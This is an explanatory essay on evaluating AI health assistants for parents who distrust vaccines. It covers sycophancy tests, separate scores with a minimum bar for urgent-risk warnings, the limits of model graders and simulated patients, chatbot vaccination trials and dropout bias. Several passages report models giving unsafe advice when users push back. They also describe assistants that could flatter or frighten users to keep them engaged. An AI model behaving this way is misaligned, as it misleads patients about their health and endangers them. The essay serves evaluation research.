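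*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with questions about 15 standard cancer treatments and 15 alternative ones. The questions came in two versions that differed only in a few words, such as "effective" and "ineffective". The models gave unsafe advice in 14.4% of conversations where the user's wording went against the evidence and in 5.1% of those where it agreed.

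The user should also object several times, because a long conversation without objections doesn't test whether a model gives in to pressure. Each of Kouzy and colleagues' conversations had five messages, and the models did better when they received all five in one conversation (5.2% unsafe) than when they received each one separately (14.7%). This seems to conflict with Joy and Farhan's finding that models give in as a conversation goes on. The likely explanation is that Kouzy and colleagues' user never argued with a correction. The user asked for information, thanked the model for advice it might not have given, and finally requested promotional text for a blog. A model that had already explained why a therapy doesn't work could draw on that explanation when the request came.

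In the MMR test, the user could first say "That doesn't sound right", then bring up the boy who stopped talking, then mention an article, and finally threaten to use another AI. None of these messages is evidence that MMR causes autism, so the assistant's answer on autism should stay the same. The user could then reveal that the girl is having chemotherapy, which should immediately change the assistant's advice about the vaccine. The tester has to control when such facts appear, as Manoranjan and colleagues did with their patients' symptoms.

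As in the training examples, some users should be right to be suspicious, and true and false complaints should use the same angry wording. Each conversation also needs several wordings. Joy and Farhan wrote ten for each of their topics to see whether models gave consistent advice when only the phrasing changed.

### Scoring four things separately

A good counsellor has to do several things that can conflict with each other, so each needs its own score.

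| Score | Conversations that count | What the assistant must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holding true claims | The first answer was correct, and the user then objected without new evidence | Give the same answer after every objection |
| Conceding true criticism | The user made a complaint that the record supports | Say that the complaint is right, without extending it to unrelated claims |
| Respect | All | Answer what the user said, without blame, ridicule or false praise |
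| Urgent-risk warnings | The user or somebody in their care could come to serious harm within days | State the danger and what to do about it at the start of the first reply |

The middle column matters because a score can mislead if it includes the wrong conversations. When Ping and colleagues measured how often models gave in to a challenge, they included only trials in which the model's first answer was correct. A model that was wrong from the start has no correct answer to abandon, so its mistake belongs in a separate count of first-answer errors.

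Evaluators should also count vague answers separately, because a parent could easily read one as permission. In Joy and Farhan's test, Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the unsafe belief in 34.7% of its answers, one of the lower rates, but another 36.3% were too vague to count as agreement or disagreement.

Suppose a developer tests two models on 1,000 conversations, each designed to test one of the four skills. The counts in this table are invented.

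| Test | Conversations | Model A passes | Model B passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holding true claims | 400 | 380 (95%) | 352 (88%) |
| Conceding true criticism | 250 | 240 (96%) | 215 (86%) |
| Respect | 300 | 291 (97%) | 264 (88%) |
| Urgent-risk warnings | 50 | 20 (40%) | 49 (98%) |
| **All conversations** | **1,000** | **931 (93.1%)** | **880 (88.0%)** |

Model A has the better average, but it failed to warn 30 of the 50 users in danger, such as the woman who stopped her blood thinner. These failures barely lower its average because urgent cases make up only a twentieth of the test. Giving the four percentages equal weight would put Model B ahead, by 90% to 82%. Equal weighting isn't enough, though, because Model A would win again, with 92%, if it had warned 40 of the 50 users and missed the other ten.

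It is safer to require a minimum score on urgent warnings, however well the model scores elsewhere. Kouzy and colleagues used a similar rule. They gave each conversation up to 12 points across six criteria, but rated it "Weak" whatever its total if the model committed a critical failure, such as helping the user do something dangerous. The test also needs enough urgent conversations. If a model passes all 50, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 urgent conversations with no failures.

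Developers should also report which failures triggered the rule. In Kouzy and colleagues' study, 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure involved promotional content. The headline result therefore depends heavily on whether a model will write an advertisement for a treatment, which few distrustful patients ask for. The study also excluded 408 of its 1,680 planned conversations because a reply had failed or broken off. The model with the highest unsafe rate, 36.8%, had only 38 of its 120 conversations left, so that figure is unreliable. Tests of an assistant should count broken replies, because real users would receive them too.

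### What a model grader can miss

Researchers can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so they usually have another language model grade them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of this practice, found that graders can mistake polished writing for good advice, share blind spots with models from the same family, and invent flaws in the replies they are grading. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that earlier studies found graders favouring longer answers and answers in a particular position, though a later study with more specific criteria found no preference for length.

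The usual safeguard is to compare a sample of the grades with human ones, but a high rate of agreement can mislead. If 95% of an assistant's replies are respectful, a grader that marks every reply as respectful will agree with the humans 95% of the time but never catch a rude one. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so this grader would score zero. On Kouzy and colleagues' six criteria, their grader agreed with at least one of two human annotators 86% of the time on average, but its kappa against the final human scores was only 0.25 to 0.56. It gave the same overall rating as the humans in 72.7% of conversations. The grader wasn't the only source of the disagreement, because on one criterion the two annotators agreed with each other only 57% of the time.

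A grader can also be too strict. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared GPT-4o's grades with clinicians' grades on conversations about suicide risk. In about a fifth of the 232 disagreements, the most common kind, GPT-4o marked a high potential for harm where a clinician marked best practice. A grader could similarly mistake "You feel they lied to you," said to a distrustful parent, for agreement with a conspiracy theory. Training the assistant on those grades would teach it to stop reflecting what users feel.

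*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a grader separately on each criterion. It cites a study by Williams and colleagues in which even the best of five graders matched clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining graders helped little. A grader may well be reliable on urgent warnings, since it only has to find a sentence telling the user to phone her clinic today. Respect is harder to judge, so a developer could test the grader on pairs of near-identical replies, one that restates a parent's view and one that endorses it, and have people who distrust medicine grade the same pairs.

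Users who distrust mainstream medicine may not want the response an expert would choose. *Ask or Answer* (2026) describes a small study in which six users compared a new method of responding to health misinformation with a simpler one. They generally preferred the new method, but one user who was strongly committed to a false belief found the simpler one easier to follow, less confrontational and less reliant on official authority. That is only one person, but the parent in the example might well react the same way.

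### Why simulated patients can't replace real ones

The simulated user is normally a language model too, and it doesn't always play its part well. *Ask or Answer* gave each simulated user a level of health literacy and a degree of commitment to a false belief. Human annotators then rated how well each one matched its description, and about a quarter scored below 4 out of 5. A simulated parent who is supposed to be stubborn but gives in after one good paragraph will make an assistant look more persuasive than it is.

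*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) directly compared simulated and real users. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, people using chatbots diagnosed medical scenarios far less accurately than the chatbots did alone.

When the team replaced the human participants with simulated users, the scores rose but were only weakly related to how real people did on the same scenarios. In 16 of 30 conversations with real users that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. One participant seemed to hold back details on purpose, to test whether the model's suggestions were right. A user who distrusts doctors might well do the same to an assistant, and a test with simulated patients who recite their whole history would not cover this.

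The models in this study are now old, but the weak link between simulated and real results is a reason to use simulations mainly to find failures. A developer shouldn't release a model that tells a simulated woman she can safely stop her blood thinner. But even if a model passes every simulated test, the developer still doesn't know whether a real parent would read past the first line of its answer.

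### When a chatbot competes with a leaflet

Most of the trials of motivational interviewing by software described earlier compared it with very little. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose child was old enough for the HPV vaccine but, as far as the parent knew, hadn't had it. On average, the parents put their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

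The team randomly divided the parents into four groups of about 324. One group received no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading HPV information from their own country's health authorities. The other two spent at least three minutes talking to GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for holding back. The "default" chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, often with long paragraphs and bullet points, while the "conversational" one used no more than three sentences at a time.

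| Result compared with no message | Public health material | Default chatbot | Conversational chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intention immediately afterwards (Cohen's *d*) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| The same result in points out of 100 | 13.5 | 12.1 | 8.4 |
| Intention after 15 days (points) | 6.1 | 3.3, not significant | 3.8 |
| Intention after 45 days (points) | 5.9 | 3.7, not significant | 3.0, not significant |
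| Odds ratio for reported vaccination by 45 days | 1.57, not significant | 1.72, not significant | 1.14, not significant |

The chatbots raised parents' intentions, but no more than a few minutes of reading public health material did. The conversational chatbot did significantly worse than the reading at first, by about 5 points. By day 45, neither chatbot had a significant effect on intention. Parents rated the default chatbot as more empathetic than the reading and spent over a minute longer with it, so a developer who measured only empathy would have chosen it, even though it was no more persuasive.

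In *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, lead researcher Sharath Chandra Guntuku told Scheffler that the effect of reading a CDC page "actually lasted longer". That slightly overstates the data. The confidence interval for the default chatbot at day 45 runs from just below zero to 7.5 points, and the 2-point difference between the chatbot and the public health material could easily be chance. Guntuku makes a stronger argument that comparing a chatbot with nothing isn't a fair test.

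The result for vaccination itself is uncertain because only 82 parents in the whole trial had reported by day 45 that their child was vaccinated. The default chatbot's odds ratio has an interval of 0.89 to 3.31, so the chatbot may have done nothing or may have helped a lot. The trial also fell short of its target of 431 parents per group, and 45 days is a short time to arrange an appointment.

More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups than the other groups. Immediately after the intervention, about 19% of the parents in each chatbot group gave no answer about their intention, compared with 13% in the reading group and 10% of those who received no message. Most of the extra losses were parents who started the second survey but didn't finish the chat and the question that followed it. Parents who dropped out had been slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general than those who stayed.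 The team estimated the missing answers from what it knew about each parent, which is reasonable if the parents who left would have answered like similar parents who stayed, but less so if they left because the chatbot annoyed them.

*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, a much larger trial, reached a similar conclusion. It recruited 7,368 Americans in October 2025 and assigned them to a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo about the HPV vaccine, a CDC brochure, or a conversation on another subject. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the vaccine conversation raised intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points out of 100 and a daughter by 7.7. The brochure raised these intentions by 8.0 and 5.5 points. The differences between the vaccine conversation and the brochure were not significant.

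Some of those people had no children yet, so they were answering about a decision they might face in ten years or more. The AI produced more changes of over 30 points, but the researchers looked for this only after seeing the data. This is worth testing again, because a conversation may suit a few people very well even if it is no better on average. Slightly more people dropped out of the brochure group (14.2%) than the AI conversation group (11.9%), but only 5.1% dropped out of the unrelated chat group, so pressure to vaccinate may drive some people away whatever form it takes.

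Another AI model checked the 15,559 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made and judged 0.4% of them medically inaccurate. That rate is low, but it amounts to about 60 claims, and a developer should read them to see whether any could hurt somebody.

These results don't mean the parent in the example should get a CDC brochure. Most people in the two trials were probably willing to learn from an agency, since the agencies' material worked on them. Sehgal and colleagues found no sign that the effects depended on parents' prior beliefs, but their trial was small for detecting such differences. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison only with parents who think health agencies lie.

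### Two chatbots that changed what people did

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, found a change in behaviour. They randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province to two groups. For two weeks, parents of girls in half the classes could use an HPV chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and drew its answers from a database public-health experts had checked. The other parents received only the usual local vaccine promotion. Afterwards, 7.1% of the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or made an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others.

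Most of these were appointments. Among 1,294 parents in the chatbot group, 75 had booked and 17 girls had received a dose. Among 1,377 parents in the comparison group, 24 had booked and one girl had received a dose. The team checked doses against official records but relied on parents' reports for appointments. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's press release, *New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake*, makes the evidence on uptake sound stronger than it is. Counting appointments was still sensible, because the version of the vaccine that most parents preferred was scarce and could take six months or more to get.

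Hou and colleagues call their analysis "intention-to-treat", which normally means including everyone the researchers randomised, but they left out 633 parents whom they couldn't follow up. This probably matters little, because both groups lost about 19%. If every lost parent counts as having done nothing, the result becomes 5.7% against 1.5%, still a clear difference.

The chatbot made no measurable difference to whether parents wanted the vaccine. Willingness fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. But 49% of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the group without it. The chatbot seems mostly to have helped willing parents go on to consult a professional.

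The Hong Kong trial provides stronger evidence on vaccination. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, recruited 374 people aged 65 or over who had never had the vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a common cause of pneumonia. Their chatbot was much simpler than a language model. Once a month for four months, it asked whether the person intended to get vaccinated and chose a video to suit the answer. People who were ready to get vaccinated received details of nearby hospitals that offered the vaccine free, and ticked a box for when and where they would have it. The chatbot also answered questions by matching keywords to a list of prepared answers.

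A year after the sessions ended, 55 of the 187 people in this group (29.4%) had got the vaccine, compared with 35 of 187 (18.7%) in a group that received a general video each month. All 90 vaccinated people sent a photograph of their receipt. The percentages count everyone who dropped out as unvaccinated, so the slightly higher dropout in the first group (16.6% against 13.4%) can't have inflated its result.

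Other chatbots have also increased vaccination. In *Chatbot-Delivered Online Intervention to Promote Seasonal Influenza Vaccination During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested similar tailored sessions with 396 older people in Hong Kong. Of those who received tailored sessions, 50.5% had a flu vaccine, compared with 35.5% of those who received untailored ones. *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* (Brown, Barrera and colleagues, 2024) found that a chatbot increased vaccination more than one-way reminders did. According to *Stakeholder Experiences With the Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Chatbot*, uptake of Covid vaccines was nearly twice as high.

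The largest reported effect comes from *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a trial with South Asian people in Hong Kong. About 68% of the chatbot group got a flu vaccine within three months, compared with 2% of the comparison group. This effect is much larger than those in the other trials, so another team should repeat the experiment before developers rely on it.

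### Why some chatbots changed behaviour

Repeated contact is one possible explanation. Hou and colleagues sent parents the chatbot link every four days, and they acknowledge that the reminders alone may have kept the vaccine on parents' minds. But the typical parent logged in only once, for about three minutes, much like the parents in Sehgal and colleagues' study. In the pneumococcal trial, both groups heard from a chatbot every month and completed about the same number of sessions on average (1.6 and 1.5), so the number of contacts can't explain why one group had more vaccinations. The Argentine comparison with ordinary reminders also suggests that reminders are only part of the explanation.

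Practical help is a better explanation. The Hong Kong chatbot told people where to go and had them choose a time, and the Chinese one could answer questions about clinics and appointments. Sehgal and colleagues offered American parents a link to book the vaccine at a pharmacy, but very few clicked it. A link may be too little help, or those parents may not have wanted the vaccine enough to use it.

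Much of the difference is probably due to the people in the trials. About three-quarters of the parents in Hou and colleagues' trial were willing to vaccinate before they saw the chatbot, and cost and shortages were holding many of them back. In the pneumococcal trial, 62% had no intention of getting the vaccine that year, but 88% had already had at least three doses of a Covid vaccine, so they were hardly people who distrusted vaccines. Some may never have thought about the pneumococcal vaccine. The parents in Sehgal and colleagues' trial started out far less willing, so practical help would have been less useful to them.

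This also applies beyond chatbots. *Multilevel Targets for Promoting Pediatric HPV Vaccination* reviewed 34 studies of programmes aimed at parents. Most of the programmes tried to improve what parents knew or thought about the HPV vaccine. Sixteen improved vaccination, twelve did not, and six had mixed results.

Researchers could separate the effects of conversation and practical help by randomly assigning parents to get a counselling conversation, help with booking, both or neither. For the parent in the example, booking help would probably do nothing until the fear of autism had eased. It might then matter a great deal, because a parent who has just changed their mind can easily change it back while waiting for an appointment.

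### How many parents a trial would need

Suppose researchers recruit parents who have put off MMR and compare a specially trained assistant with an ordinary one. They expect 20% of the parents using the ordinary assistant to vaccinate within six months and hope the trained assistant will raise this to 25%. They want an 80% chance of detecting that rise (the trial's *power*) and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none.

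The number of parents needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance, and 0.05 is the difference the researchers want to detect. The formula divides by the square of that difference, so detecting a small effect requires a very large trial.

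| Rise in uptake | Parents needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 20% to 30% | About 290 |
| 20% to 25% | About 1,090 |
| 20% to 22% | About 6,500 |

A trial with 324 parents in each group, about as many as Sehgal and colleagues had, would have only a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%. Finding no effect would therefore be poor evidence that the assistant didn't work. Wang and colleagues needed only 121 people per group for the pneumococcal trial because they planned to detect a rise from 15% to 30%. They recruited 187 to allow for dropout. They observed a gain of about 11 points, smaller than planned, with a confidence interval from 2 to 19.

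The four-group trial of conversation and booking help doesn't need twice as many parents. If neither changes how well the other works, researchers can compare everyone who had the conversation with everyone who didn't, then do the same for booking help. About 2,180 parents in total would be enough to test both. Testing whether the two work better together would take many more.

A trial needs fewer people to detect a change in intention than in uptake, because an intention score can register small changes in everyone, whereas uptake changes only when somebody goes to a clinic. But intention and uptake don't always change together. The Chinese chatbot increased bookings without changing willingness, and both of Sehgal and colleagues' chatbots increased intention without a detectable change in vaccination. A trial that measured only intention would have missed the benefit in China and might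 have overstated the benefit of Sehgal and colleagues' chatbots.

### How dropout can create a false benefit

In an invented example, 1,000 parents use the trained assistant, another 1,000 read a leaflet, and neither changes whether anyone vaccinates. In each group, 200 parents vaccinate, as they would have anyway. The assistant annoys 200 of the firmest refusers, who drop out before the final survey, while only 50 refusers drop out of the leaflet group.

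| | Leaflet | Trained assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parents randomised | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Parents who vaccinate | 200 | 200 |
| Refusers who drop out | 50 | 200 |
| Uptake among parents who answer the survey | 200 of 950 (21%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| Uptake among everyone randomised | 20% | 20% |

The survey makes the assistant look about 4 points better than the leaflet, although the assistant's only effect was to drive more people away. If it treated refusers worse and more of them left, it would look better still. Dropout as uneven as in Sehgal and colleagues' study, 19% against 13%, would create a smaller false gain of under 2 points, even if every parent who left was a refuser. That could still matter, because the true effect is likely to be only a few points.

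The best protection against bias from parents dropping out is to get their permission at the start to check vaccination records, and then look up every child, including those whose parents left after one message. Where there are no records, researchers can count the children of parents who dropped out as unvaccinated and check whether the counselling still shows a benefit, but this can make a group look worse than it was if it lost more parents who did vaccinate. They should report both results, along with how many parents left each group and when.

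Dropout also matters in itself, because parents who leave don't hear the warning signs of measles or the advice to phone a doctor after contact with a case. Paid trials understate dropout, so a developer could learn more from ordinary use by randomly assigning consenting users to different versions of the assistant and counting how many stop replying after the first correction. Keeping people in the chat shouldn't become a target, though, because an assistant could easily do that by flattering them, and some parents leave because they have got what they needed, such as the doctor's phone number.

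### Measuring trust months later

An assistant might raise MMR uptake by frightening parents, who then resent it and avoid the clinic when the next vaccine is due. This would look like a success in a trial that measured only MMR uptake. Sehgal and colleagues checked whether their chatbots changed parents' intentions about flu and Covid vaccines, and found no effect. But none of the reported outcomes in their trial, the Chinese trial or the pneumococcal trial shows whether people's trust in their own doctor changed.

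Researchers could ask parents how much they trust the girl's doctor and whether they would tell that doctor about a remedy they were using, both before the conversation and six months later. Researchers could also check whether the girl went to her next check-up, since attendance is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer.

Trust in the assistant is harder to interpret, because people also trust chatbots that flatter them. Researchers could therefore show parents two answers to a new health question, one sound and one subtly wrong, and ask which they would rely on. If parents who used the trained assistant trust it more but choose the wrong answer more often, the assistant has made them easier to mislead.
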